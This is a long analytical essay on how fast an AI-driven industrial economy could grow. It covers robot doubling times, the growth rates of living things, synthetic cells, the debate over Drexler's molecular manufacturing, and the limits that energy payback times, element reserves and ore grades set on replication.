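Davidson and Hadshar divide an industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could monitor what they did and tell them how to improve. AI would also plan the work of whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar guess that more productive workers would double output, better-run companies would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again, increasing output about tenfold in total. Since this stage needs no new robots, it could start before robots are good enough to replace people.

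A tenfold gain seems optimistic. The figure for companies comes from comparing the best firms with average ones, and some of that gap is due to location, prices or better equipment, which AI advice wouldn't change. Factories would also need ten times the raw materials and electricity. Even a twofold gain would still speed up the building of the first automated factories.

In the second stage, robots take over the physical work. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the robots' initial doubling time in two ways. The first uses figures for American manufacturing, which produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. This suggests a doubling time of about two years, which night shifts and better management by AI might cut to one year or less.

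The other method starts with a $100,000 humanoid robot that does $240,000 of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. But the price of a robot today covers only a small part of the cost of the factory, because the manufacturer spreads that cost over many years. Robots that doubled every few months would have to build new factories constantly. Including the cost of those factories raises the estimated doubling time to between one and two years, and savings on human planning and management reduce it to about one year.

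These estimates agree with Binder's but aren't independent evidence, because Davidson and Hadshar thank him for suggesting the method based on physical capital. Binder's version is more thorough because it follows the whole supply chain. Davidson and Hadshar also say in the report that the first doublings would probably take "a few years", which fits Binder's results for the transition. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years while demand was high, so there are precedents for doubling times of about that length, at least for single products.

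Unlike Binder, Davidson and Hadshar forecast that growth would speed up as production became cheaper. Manufacturers usually cut costs as they gain experience, and if a robot takes half as much equipment and work to make, robots can multiply twice as fast. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from the record of other industries that the number of robots would double one to five times before their growth rate doubled.

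Suppose the doubling time halves every three doublings, as in the economy as a whole, and the first doubling takes a year. Each doubling would then take about 79% as long as the one before. After 17 doublings, in less than five years, there would be 131,000 times as many robots, and they would be doubling about once a week. If the doubling time halved every five doublings instead, the robots would be doubling weekly after about seven and a half years, and there would be several hundred million times as many as at the start.

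This extrapolation is much weaker than the estimate for the first doublings. Companies made the past savings over decades, with time for research and several generations of equipment, and nobody knows whether they could make the same savings as easily in a few years. Robots are also only one part of the system, and Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that factories or power stations would slow down the rest if they got cheaper more slowly than robots.

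The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of objects. Smaller things are generally quicker to build, partly because they have more surface for their size through which to take in material. Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, mainly because some small animals already reproduce that fast. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and William MacAskill also discuss the case for weekly doubling times. It is unclear how ordinary factories could double that fast, so the case depends on whether engineers can build replicators that are more like living things.

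## Self-replicating cells and molecular machines

Some organisms make complete copies of themselves in minutes, which is the usual proof that fast replication is possible. But this doesn't settle whether anything that copies itself so quickly could also do the work of an industry, or whether engineers could build it.

### How fast living things double

Among harmless bacteria, the fastest known is *Vibrio natriegens*, which biologists first found in salt-marsh mud. It doubles in 9.4 minutes, less than half the time that the common laboratory bacterium *E. coli* needs, according to *High-cell-density fed-batch cultivations of Vibrio natriegens*. Organisms that live on light take hours or days, and animals take days or weeks:

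| Organism | Doubling time | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| *Vibrio natriegens* (bacterium) | 9.4 minutes | Rich broth |
| *Synechococcus* UTEX 2973 (cyanobacterium) | 1.9 hours | 41°C, constant strong light, extra carbon dioxide |
| *Picochlorum celeri* (alga) | About 2 hours | Strong light |
| *Wolffia* (duckweed) | 1–2 days | Good conditions |
| Fruit fly | A few days | Ideal conditions |
| House fly | 3.7–5.9 days | Five populations from dairies |
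| Rat | About 6 weeks | Good conditions |

The figure for cyanobacteria, which are photosynthetic bacteria, comes from *Synechococcus elongatus UTEX 2973, a fast growing cyanobacterial chassis for biosynthesis*. The alga figure comes from *Cas9 deletion of lutein biosynthesis in the marine alga Picochlorum celeri*, the duckweed figure from *Structural and functional properties of bacterial communities associated with rootless duckweed*, and the house fly figure from *Resistance to insect growth regulators and age-stage, two-sex life table*. The fruit fly and rat figures are Forethought's.

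The fastest of these are records, and growth is usually slower. Many other cyanobacteria take 4 to 12 hours to double. *Unraveling the impact of pH, sodium concentration, and medium osmolality* notes that *V. natriegens* has reached its top speed only for short periods, and mainly in broths containing ready-made amino acids and vitamins. Like a lunar factory that imports its microchips, the bacterium grows quickly partly because it doesn't have to make its most complicated parts. Flies also eat food made by other organisms. Cyanobacteria and duckweed are better models for a self-sufficient industry, since they need little besides light, carbon dioxide, water and minerals.

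### Why small things copy faster

If small organisms grew faster only because they have more surface area relative to their volume, growth rate would fall in proportion to the cube root of mass, so an organism 1,000 times as heavy would grow a tenth as fast.

The actual relationship between size and growth rate is weaker. Lynch, Trickovic and Kempes (2022), in *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size*, compared the maximum growth rates of 934 kinds of organism. Among animals and single-celled eukaryotes that feed on other organisms, a thousandfold increase in mass slows growth only about fourfold. Among photosynthetic organisms, it slows growth at most twofold. Among bacteria that feed on organic matter, the trend reverses, and species ten times as heavy grow about twice as fast.

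Lynch and colleagues suggest that much of the slowdown in larger organisms is an accident of evolution. Large organisms have smaller populations, so chance plays a bigger part in which genes survive, and natural selection can't remove mutations that slow growth only slightly. If this hypothesis is right, engineers wouldn't have to accept the same slowdown in large machines.

For the fastest bacteria, the limit seems to be the ribosome, the molecular machine that builds proteins by joining amino acids in the order that a strand of RNA specifies. An *E. coli* ribosome contains about 7,500 amino acids and can join about 20 a second, so it needs a little over six minutes to make the protein for another ribosome. Even a cell whose only protein was in its ribosomes couldn't double faster than that. The same calculation gives the time a machine tool needs to make another machine tool. *V. natriegens*,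 which doubles in 9.4 minutes, is already close to the limit, partly because it makes so many ribosomes. *Is faster always better?*, a critical review of the species, reports at least 13 sets of genes for ribosomal RNA, compared with seven in *E. coli*.

### From one cell to a billion tonnes

A bacterium weighs about 10^−12 grams. A billion tonnes is 10^15 grams, which is 10^27 (about 2^90) times as much, so a single bacterium would need about 90 doublings to reach that mass. At one doubling an hour, that takes 90 hours, or just under four days. The colony would weigh about a gram after 40 hours, a tonne after 60 and a million tonnes after 80. At the top growth rate of *V. natriegens*, reaching a billion tonnes would take 14 hours.

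Real populations stop growing long before this. A litre of broth normally supports a few grams of bacteria, which a single cell can produce in about 42 doublings. By then, the bacteria have used up the food or the oxygen, or their waste has poisoned them. Outdoors, viruses and predators also kill them. *Prochlorococcus*, one of the most abundant organisms in the sea, takes a day or more to divide.

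Organisms that live on light run short of it even when they have plenty of everything else. Once algae absorb nearly all the sunlight that falls on a pond, additional algae only shade each other, so the pond stops doubling and adds a fixed weight each day. At one doubling every two hours, a gram of the alga *P. celeri* would become about four kilograms in a day. *Picochlorum celeri as a model system for robust outdoor algal growth* reports that it produced an average of 31.2 grams per square metre per day over 111 days in outdoor ponds, which was an exceptionally good result for a marine alga. At that rate, growing a billion tonnes in a year would take about 88,000 square kilometres of ponds, roughly the area of Portugal. Growing it in four days would take eight million square kilometres, more than the area of Australia.

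Machines would also be limited by heat and raw materials, but not always in the same ways as living things. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher points out that most of the open ocean is nearly empty of life because nutrients sink out of the sunlit water. Life is abundant where currents bring them back up. Biological populations often stop growing because they can't reach the materials they need, but an industry could use mines, pipes and ships to get them, and could even pump nutrients up from the seabed, which plankton can't do.

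### Algae, ribosomes and flies as factories

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that general-purpose, self-copying factories already exist. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe algae as solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide that can copy themselves in less than a day. The ribosomes inside algae build any protein they are given instructions for. Nearly identical ribosomes make proteins in bacteria, fruit flies and porcupines.

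Ribosomes can also make other materials indirectly. Some of the proteins they build are enzymes, which speed up particular chemical reactions. Enzymes make lignin, the stiff material in wood, and help form bone in animals.

Yudkowsky and Soares treat all this as a lower limit on what is possible, because evolution is a poor designer. It can rarely make several changes at once if each is useless without the others. In giraffes, for instance, a nerve between the brain and the throat runs down the neck, loops around the main artery near the heart and comes back up, a detour of about 15 feet that no engineer would choose. Evolution also builds mostly with proteins, and the forces that hold proteins in their folded shapes are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a much smarter designer to use ribosomes to make a first set of tools, then use those tools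 to make smaller, more precise ones from stronger materials.

Their argument shows that a microscopic machine, such as an alga, can follow general instructions, run on sunlight and copy itself within hours, but it is weaker on the range of things such machines could make. A ribosome is a general-purpose builder of proteins only, and no known protein makes a transistor or a copper cable. Cells do make strong materials, but much more slowly than they copy themselves. An oak, for example, takes decades to grow enough wood for a useful beam.

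Shulman's comparison with fruit flies partly meets this objection, because a fly is much more complicated than an alga. He says fruit flies can multiply a hundredfold within weeks, and each new fly has a working body and a tiny nervous system. The house fly measurements show that this is realistic, since the fastest-growing population multiplied about 89-fold every 24-day generation. So the number of bodies that can move, sense their surroundings and process information can double within days.

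The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that larger and more complex organisms double more slowly, and that the same might be true of an economy that has to make computer chips. Shulman agreed that the trend is real but attributed much of it to food. Wild animals spend most of their energy looking for food, while farmed chickens with unlimited feed grow to an enormous size in six weeks. People also need years to learn adult skills, which a copied AI has from the start. Lynch and colleagues' results support Shulman to some extent, since they suggest that size itself slows growth less than biologists had assumed.

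Shulman uses the flies to show that physics doesn't forbid a fast doubling time, and he doesn't predict that industry will double as fast as they do. He thinks solar power could reach a doubling time of about a month after a great deal of further innovation. The flies support his point about physics, but they don't show that a system which also makes steel, chips and power lines could match them.

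### From biomass to useful machinery

How much power an AI would gain from a billion tonnes of cells depends on what the cells can do, so they can't be equated with the same mass of industry. Rice farmers already leave roughly a billion tonnes of straw in their fields every year, and owning all of it would give an AI very little power.

Self-replicating cells can't supply much power to an electricity grid. The 31 grams of algae that a square metre of pond produces in a day contain about 600 kilojoules of chemical energy, an average of about 7 watts. Burning the algae in a power station would yield 2 or 3 watts of electricity, before subtracting the energy needed to dry them. A square metre of solar panel in the same sunny place averages about 50 watts. Some animals generate electricity directly, but even an electric eel produces only brief pulses.

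Cells also move energy slowly over long distances. A tree sends sugar through its sap at roughly a metre an hour, while a power line can deliver electricity a thousand kilometres away almost instantly. Cells can't work at high temperatures either. No known organism grows above about 122°C, far below the temperature at which steel melts, around 1,500°C.

Cells can build large, stable structures such as trees and coral reefs, but the fastest-growing organisms don't. Duckweeds descend from plants with roots and well-developed water-carrying vessels, and they lost much of this anatomy as they adapted to floating on ponds. *Wolffia*, the fastest-growing duckweed, has no roots. The Salk Institute (2021) studied its genome to learn how plants trade growth against other functions, such as growing roots and resisting pests.

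An engineered cell would face a similar trade-off. If it devoted half of its protein production to something other than copying itself, it would grow roughly half as fast. Even without that burden, photosynthetic microbes grow slowly by industrial standards, and *Toward Sustainability*, a review of their use in making chemicals, calls their slow growth and modest yield a main bottleneck.

Forethought argues that to rebuild an economy, a replicator would need not only to copy itself quickly but also to make the machines that make all other machines. Built-in instincts might tell it when to switch from copying itself to building, or it might follow instructions from an AI. Bacteria are probably too simple for this. Fruit flies have brains but are weak, so Forethought also considers rats, with their six-week doubling time, as a more cautious benchmark.

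One speculative proposal would combine the fast reproduction of insects with the strength of larger bodies. AI would design fly-like creatures that multiplied on cheap feed until there were a billion tonnes of them, then merged into large robots through something like metamorphosis. But metamorphosis rebuilds a single animal, and there is no known case of millions of separate insects merging into one large body. The designers would also need a way to give the robots new instructions.

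The geneticist George Church has discussed a less extreme version, "bio-bots" that combine biology's speed of replication with human inventions such as radio. According to Web Directions' *A billion years of evolution in a single afternoon*, this would require both cells that can use a wider range of materials and a better understanding of how bodies develop.

A mixed system seems more plausible than a purely biological one. Fast-growing cells could make chemicals, plastics and food, while ordinary factories made metals, chips and power lines. The factories would probably determine how fast the whole system grew.

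### Synthetic cells and AI-written genomes

Biologists are much better at altering cells than at designing them. In 2010, the J. Craig Venter Institute chemically synthesized a complete bacterial genome and put it into an existing cell of a related species, which then grew using the new genome. In 2016, the institute reduced this genome to 473 genes, fewer than in any other known organism that can grow by itself in the laboratory.

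The smaller cell, called JCVI-syn3.0, doubled about every three hours, while the 901-gene version that the team had started from took about one hour. At first, nobody knew what 149 of the remaining genes did, although most of them were essential. Researchers have since identified many of their functions.

In 2023, a team at Indiana University reported that a close relative of this minimal cell had evolved to regain all of its lost fitness after 2,000 generations. Such evolution is useful for fast growth, but less so for a machine that should keep doing what its designers intended, because in any population of replicators that can mutate, variants that stop making their intended product and only copy themselves will tend to take over.

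Other researchers are trying to assemble a cell from separate molecules. Since 2001, they have been able to make proteins from DNA instructions in a test tube by mixing purified ribosomes, enzymes and other components. The hard part is getting the mixture to replace all of its own components, which is the closure problem again. In 2020, a team in Lausanne got such a mixture to regenerate several of its own proteins for most of a day, but the researchers had to keep supplying everything else, including the ribosomes. By the end of 2025, nobody had reported a cell assembled from non-living parts that could grow and divide indefinitely.

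In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that AI language models trained on DNA had designed working genomes for a small virus that infects only bacteria. The researchers tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. This was an advance because the models had to produce a complete set of genes that functioned together.

Designing a viral genome is still a long way from designing an organism. The viral genomes had about 5,400 letters of DNA, compared with 531,000 for JCVI-syn3.0 and 4.6 million for *E. coli*. A virus also relies on its host's ribosomes and energy supply, so it avoids most of the closure problem. The Arc Institute's Evo 2 model has generated sequences as long as a small bacterium's genome, but when the institute released it in 2025, nobody had shown that such a sequence could sustain a living cell.

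The xenobot, a clump of frog cells less than a millimetre wide, is probably the closest thing to a living robot that builds copies of itself. In 2021, researchers at Tufts University and the University of Vermont found that xenobots swimming among loose frog cells pushed them into piles, some of which grew into new xenobots. A computer search found a C-shaped body that sustained replication for more generations, but replication still stopped after a few. The xenobots needed a dish full of ready-made cells, much as von Neumann's machine needed a sea of parts, and they built nothing except more xenobots.

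A programmable organism that could build useful things would therefore have to combine abilities that researchers have shown only separately, if at all. Its designers would need to understand its genome, specify its body plan, send it new instructions, and give it the chemistry to make materials that no cell makes now. AI could speed up all of this work, but the designs would still need laboratory tests.

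An organism could matter even if it weren't useful, and one that only grows and spreads may be much easier to make than one that builds things. In December 2024, 38 scientists urged their colleagues not to create mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of life's usual molecules, because the bacteria could cause severe and lasting harm.

### Drexler's molecular factories

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed avoiding the limits of cells by building with stronger materials. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he imagined "assemblers", tiny machines that would follow instructions for where to place reactive molecules. Chemists ordinarily mix molecules and let them collide at random. In Drexler's scheme, called molecular manufacturing, a machine would instead press each molecule against a chosen spot so that it bonded only there.

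His first estimate of replication speed assumed a replicator made of a billion atoms that placed a million atoms a second. It would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be 68 billion replicators.

His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) gives a slower and more careful estimate. It describes a desktop factory full of fixed molecular machinery that could make its own weight in products in about an hour. Yudkowsky and Soares use this work to support their claim that such replicators could double every hour, and they call its calculations intentionally conservative.

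Small machines can work quickly because their parts travel short distances. If a metre-long robot arm swings back and forth once a second, an arm one ten-millionth as long with the same tip speed would swing ten million times a second. Drexler assumed much slower motion to limit friction and heat, but the advantage is still very large. An arm of four million atoms that placed a million atoms a second would take four seconds to handle as many atoms as it contained. Most of the hour in his larger estimate comes from the other work a complete factory has to do.

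Later designers worked out some of the parts atom by atom. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a planetary gear of about 3,500 atoms, roughly a third as many as in a molecule of haemoglobin, and a robot arm of 2,596 atoms. They also describe an artificial red blood cell that Robert Freitas designed on paper in 1998. It would store oxygen under high pressure in a diamond or corundum shell and deliver 236 times as much oxygen per unit of volume as a natural cell.

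All of these calculations assume finished machines. They give good reason to think that such machines would work very quickly, but much less reason to think that anyone can build them. This is because each design needs tools that can place atoms precisely, and the obvious way to make such tools is with other tools of the same kind.

### Smalley's objections

The best-known critic of molecular manufacturing was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In a 2001 *Scientific American* article, he first showed why it would need self-replicating machines. A single machine that placed a billion atoms a second would take 19 million years to make about 30 grams of material. Making useful amounts would require a vast number of machines, which would have to build one another.

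Smalley then argued that such machines were impossible. Controlling a chemical reaction, he said, requires controlling all the atoms near the new bond, perhaps a dozen. A separate finger for each atom wouldn't fit, because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which an atom would bond to the finger holding it and not come off.

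Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers for individual atoms. In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in 2003, he said his machines would position whole reactive molecules and let ordinary chemical forces complete the reactions. Enzymes and ribosomes already work without a finger for every atom, so no law of nature requires one.

Smalley accepted the example of enzymes and ribosomes, but argued that they work in water and can make only things that are stable there, which rules out most of the materials of modern industry, such as steel, copper and silicon crystals. He said Drexler's machines would share this limit if they contained something like enzymes. He also asked what would guide the reactions if they didn't, since pushing two molecules together doesn't ensure that they will react in the intended way.

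Drexler answered that his factories would not need water or enzymes. Conveyors would carry the molecules, and mechanical arms would bring them together at the right place and angle. He thought Smalley was attacking a different proposal, but Smalley thought Drexler was avoiding the chemistry, and neither persuaded the other.

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers. Ribosomes show that molecular machines can build to order, and some enzymes work in liquids that contain hardly any water. But Smalley's demand for specific reactions was fair. A machine that built diamond-like parts would need reactions that form every kind of bond in them with very few errors, and only experiments can show that such a set of reactions exists.

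In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council similarly found that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such systems. It recommended experiments to test the theory.

By 2004, Drexler no longer thought free-roaming replicators were necessary. In a paper that year, he and Chris Phoenix argued that fixed factories could also grow exponentially by building more factories, even if none could survive in the wild.

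### What chemists have built

Researchers have since demonstrated several parts of the proposal. In 2003, a group in Osaka used the tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom from a surface and put another back, using only mechanical contact. This showed that a machine can break and make a chosen bond mechanically, and that the atom need not stick to the tip. But such microscopes work on only a few atoms at a time, and they are vastly larger than anything they make.

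Chemists have also made a very simple imitation of the ribosome. In 2013, David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester reported a ring-shaped molecule that moved along a molecular thread, picked up three amino acids and joined them in order. Adding each amino acid took about 12 hours. A natural ribosome is nearly a million times as fast and can make almost any sequence, but this machine could make only the sequence already laid out on its thread.

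DNA has proved easier to build with because its strands stick together in predictable ways. In 2018, a group in Munich made a DNA arm about 25 nanometres long that an electric field could turn within thousandths of a second. In 2017, researchers at New York University had come closer to replication with small DNA rafts that acted as templates for new ones. The rafts doubled in number with each cycle of heat and ultraviolet light, reaching more than seven million copies in 24 cycles. They copied a pattern but made none of their own parts, since the researchers supplied ready-made pieces and controlled the heat and light.

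Protein design has improved the most, largely thanks to AI. In 2022, the laboratory of David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design, described designed proteins that assemble themselves into an axle inside a ring, though the axle had no motor. Designed proteins are the most likely first step on Yudkowsky and Soares' path from ribosomes to harder materials, because cells can already manufacture them in quantity.

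By the end of 2025, more than 30 years after *Nanosystems*, nobody had published a molecular machine that built other machines from hard, dry materials, let alone one that could copy itself. This is evidence that the problem is difficult, but it doesn't show that it is insoluble, because few people have worked directly on Drexler's version of it. After the dispute with Smalley, most nanotechnology funding went to new materials, electronics and medicine. Millions of AI researchers could try many more routes, but no one has yet demonstrated the first tool they would need.

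## Energy, heat and raw materials as limits on replication

Anything that copies itself, whether an alga or a steel mill, has to gather the energy to build the copies. If it also builds its own power supply, the supply's energy payback time limits how fast it can grow. This is the time an energy source takes to produce the energy used to build it. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day has a payback time of ten days.

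If all the energy from panels with a ten-day energy payback time went into making more panels, each day's energy would add a tenth to their number. The growth rate can therefore be no higher than one divided by the payback time, or 0.1 a day. Because the new panels also help to make panels, the total would double in about seven days (0.693 × 10). An economy that ran on these panels could grow faster for a while by taking energy from other uses, but it couldn't keep doubling in less than seven days, however good its robots were.

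### What present technology allows

Silicon panels in large solar farms take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them. Binder calculated how this kind of delay limits growth in a fully automated economy, using the same American accounts as for his other estimates. He assumes round-the-clock shifts and leaves out offices and other things that only human workers need. With today's mix of fuels, the maximum growth rate is 1.15 a year, a doubling about every seven months. If electricity from solar farms replaced all the fossil fuels, the maximum would drop to 0.48 a year, a doubling about every 17 months.

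Solar farms cause the drop because they take so long to reproduce themselves. Counting the whole supply chain, they would need about 19 months to generate the electricity to build an equal number of new ones. By the same measure, the machine-tool industry needs only about a month to make the machine tools for a second industry of its size. Even if energy were free, today's methods would allow a growth rate of only about 1.5 a year, because the economy would still have to make its machinery and steel.

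### A solar film that pays back in a day

Most of the material in an ordinary solar panel is there to keep it working outdoors for 25 years. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel only has to last long enough to help build its successors. Binder, with help from the AI model Claude, designed a panel that would last a year and use as little material as possible.

The result is a plastic film like the sheeting farmers lay over soil. Robots would roll it out on the ground and fasten it with steel staples. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a crystal that absorbs light very well, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. One layer absorbs visible light, and the other absorbs the infrared light that passes through the first.

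At a sunny site, sunlight averages about 200 watts per square metre over day and night. The film turns a quarter of this into electricity, and dust, heat and other losses take a fifth of that, which leaves 40 watts. Making a square metre of film takes 4.08 megajoules, so the payback time is

4,080,000 joules ÷ 40 watts = 102,000 seconds

or about 1.2 days. Plastic sheets account for nearly half of the 4.08 megajoules, and layers of aluminium oxide that keep out moisture for another 29%. The perovskite accounts for only about 7%.

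Nobody makes such films on a large scale yet. The best two-layer perovskite cells in laboratories convert 28% of sunlight into electricity, so the assumed efficiency is realistic. It is less certain that a thin film would survive a year of rain and sun.

### The minimum energy for making a material

Better chemistry could make the film cheaper still, but not by a large factor. Any material takes some minimum amount of energy to make from natural raw materials. Chemists calculate it from the difference in Gibbs free energy, roughly the energy available to do useful work, between the raw materials and the product. No technology can do better than this minimum. Binder uses these figures for some of the materials in his design:

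| Material | Energy to make it today (MJ/kg) | Thermodynamic minimum (MJ/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 76 | 29 |
| Silicon for power electronics | 66 | 8 |
| Copper | 37 | Below zero |
| Polyethylene | 28 | 17.5 |
| Steel | 13 | 6.6 |
| Porcelain | 11 | 0.02 |

Industry is closer to the minimum than the table suggests, because its figures for today include the heat power stations waste when they burn fuel. An aluminium smelter uses about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. That is 54 megajoules per kilogram, less than twice the minimum.

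The theoretical minimum energy needed to produce copper is below zero, because its usual ore contains sulphur, and turning the sulphur into sulphuric acid releases more energy than freeing the metal takes. In practice, producing copper still takes a lot of energy, largely because miners have to crush about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal.

The best iron and aluminium plants have hardly got closer to the minimum in decades. Further savings usually require more equipment, for instance to recover waste heat, which also takes energy to build. Even if every step reached its minimum, the film's payback time would only fall from 1.2 days to about nine hours. Using less material saves far more. The film weighs about 100 grams per square metre, roughly a hundredth as much as an ordinary panel with a glass cover.

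### From one day to sixteen

The film can't run a smelter at night or a factory a thousand kilometres away. Binder adds the rest of the system step by step:

| What the estimate includes | Energy payback time | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Film only | 1.2 days | 0.8 days |
| Local cables and voltage converters | 1.7 days | 1.2 days |
| Storage for the night | 4.3 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 km of transmission | 10.4 days | 7 days |
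| Factories that make all of this | – | 13 days |
| Delays in processing and construction | – | 16 days |

A battery takes more energy to build than it can hold at one time. Binder chose iron-air batteries, which turn iron ore into metal as they charge and let it rust as they discharge. Iron ore takes very little energy to produce, but the complete battery still takes 3.8 megajoules to build for each megajoule it can deliver per charge. It also loses about 45% of the electricity that goes in. One of its catalysts has worked for only hundreds of hours in tests but would have to last a year.

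Storage saves energy when solar power is sent over long distances. Without storage, a power line has to carry the midday peak and carries nothing at night, so it needs about 2.5 times as much metal. For a 1,000-kilometre line, the energy payback time is 10.4 days with storage and 12.3 days without. At 3,000 kilometres it is 28 days even with storage, so a fast-growing economy would build its factories close to its solar fields.

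Factories matter more in a fast-growing economy than in a slow one. An aluminium smelting cell takes about 2.6 terajoules to build, as much energy as goes into the aluminium it makes in 16 days. Spread over decades of production, this is negligible. But if the economy doubles every two weeks, the average cell is less than three weeks old, and building it adds nearly 80% to the energy cost of the aluminium. Binder estimates the same break-even time for each of 36 processes and then solves

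g × (P + Cg) = 1

where *g* is the growth rate and *P* is the payback time without factories, 10.4 days. To get *C*, he multiplies the days that each process adds to the payback time by that process's break-even time, and adds up the results. The total is 154 days squared, which gives a growth rate of 0.054 a day, or a doubling every 13 days.

Delays add the last three days. Refining copper takes about a week, and a solar field that robots finish at sunset produces nothing until morning. Most of the factories would take two or three weeks to build. The hottest would take up to five weeks, because furnace linings crack if they heat up too quickly.

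Claude estimated these very short construction times, as well as the weights of the factories. Binder checked the weights by substituting the much heavier equipment of today's industries, which lengthened the doubling time from 13 days to 32. If each factory also took six months to build, his method would give a doubling time of roughly two months. The result depends on how well AI could redesign heavy industry, but even the pessimistic estimate of two months is about a ninth of the 17 months that today's solar technology allows.

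The 16-day limit accounts only for energy, so an economy wouldn't necessarily be able to double that fast. Robots, vehicles and chips need longer supply chains and more precise manufacturing than solar film does. Binder thinks producing them might well be slower, and finds their production speed harder to estimate from physics.

Molecular machines face the same limits if they store power overnight or send it across a country, because the same physics applies to batteries and cables made by nanotechnology. Machines that did everything locally could avoid most of these limits, and Binder can't rule out doubling times of several days for them.

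### Which elements run short

The solar system would also need enough of every element in it. Binder compares its needs with world reserves, the deposits that miners can already exploit at a profit. Dividing one by the other shows roughly how much power the system could supply before each element ran short:

| Element | Needed for 100 terawatts (million tonnes) | Reserves (million tonnes) | Reserves run out at about |
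|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | 0.19 at most | 60 terawatts |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 6.3 | 70 terawatts |
| Tin | 1.2 | 6 | 480 terawatts |
| Nickel | 26 | 140 | 540 terawatts |
| Copper | 88 | 980 | 1,100 terawatts |
| Lead | 6.1 | 95 | 1,600 terawatts |
| Iron | 2,751 | 87,000 | 3,200 terawatts |

Caesium and iodine, both used in the perovskite film, would run short within two doublings of the world's current power use of about 18 terawatts. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, though extracting it would cost more, and Binder thinks engineers could design the film without caesium.

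Binder expects copper to become a constraint only once panels cover most of the world's land, but by his own figures it would happen sooner. His table lists 1.5 billion tonnes of known copper resources, a wider category than reserves, which is enough for less than a third of the land. His conclusion holds only with the 5 to 6 billion tonnes in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which include undiscovered deposits. But aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment. For the same current, an aluminium wire is thicker but weighs half as much, and aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust.

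The table covers only one generation of panels. While the system doubles every few weeks, nearly all the panels are new, so there is little to recycle. Once growth stopped, the owners would have to replace every panel each year, and they would use up the scarce elements very quickly unless they recycled nearly all of the old material.

### Poorer ores and scarcer fuels

Metals get more expensive well before they run out, because miners use the best ore first. Copper ore contained about 2% metal in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Since nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines would take about as much copper as has been mined so far. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that the ore would then contain about 0.37% copper. For an economy ten times today's size, the ore would contain about 0.15%, and mining a tonne of copper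 would take about 3.3 times as much equipment as now.

In rock with less than about 0.1% copper, the copper atoms are scattered through the crystals of ordinary minerals instead of forming separate grains that a mill can sort out. Freeing them means breaking down the rock chemically, which takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Nickel, zinc, tin and lead probably have similar thresholds, but iron and aluminium don't. Even in an economy ten times as large, mining a tonne of iron would take at most 1.4 times as much equipment.

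Poorer ores would hardly slow growth over the first few doublings. Binder notes that mining is only about 1% of output. In his tables, the extra equipment for metal mines lowers the growth rate by about 0.02 a year, which lengthens a doubling time of ten and a half months by just over a week. A few rare elements could be harder to replace. Dysprosium, for example, helps strong magnets work at high temperatures, and getting more of it means mining 50 to 100 times its weight in other rare earths, most of which would have no buyer.

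Oil is a tighter limit. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and could recover perhaps 1,500 billion more. Much of the oil burned so far went into making today's buildings and machines, and duplicating them with today's methods would take another 700 to 1,000 billion barrels. An economy five times as large would need at least 2,500 billion barrels, more than exists outside oil shale. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size, and coal would last much longer. A reader pointed out that factories can turn gas or coal into liquid fuel, and Binder agreed that substitutes would remove the limit set by oil.

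The climate is a more serious reason to stop burning fossil fuels. Until solar technology improves, however, anyone who stops will be at a disadvantage, because owners who ignored the damage could double their industry every seven months instead of every 17. Binder's other estimates of the doubling time for an electrified economy at today's costs are longer, closer to two years than one.

### Living matter and rock as feedstock

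Feedstock explains part of the difference in speed between cells and factories. A bacterium in broth absorbs ready-made amino acids, and joining them into protein takes only about two megajoules per kilogram. Industry has to dig up, crush and melt rock, and uses from ten to nearly a hundred megajoules to produce each kilogram of most materials.

Living matter would also supply replicators with energy. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) asks how quickly molecular machines could eat the biosphere, an imagined disaster often called "grey goo", and points out that hardly anything else is a source of both carbon and power. Rock provides almost no energy. Its natural radioactivity yields less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, while the usual designs for molecular machines need at least 100,000 watts for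 the same volume. Replicators that fed on rock would therefore need sunlight or some other outside supply.

But the supply of living matter is small. Freitas estimates that all organisms together contain about 1.1 trillion tonnes of carbon. An average square metre of land holds about 100 megajoules of usable energy in its plants and other organisms. The same square metre can receive that much energy from sunlight in about ten clear days, so eating living things would give replicators a fast start but not a lasting supply of power.

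Living matter also contains little of some elements that replicators would need. Drexler's designs for molecular machinery contain 4% to 8% sulphur by weight, compared with about 0.2% in the human body. Freitas calculates that waiting for enough sulphur could make replication take up to 41 times as long, although better designs might need less of it. Machines that used only plants as raw material would also get very little copper for cables or iron for steel beams.

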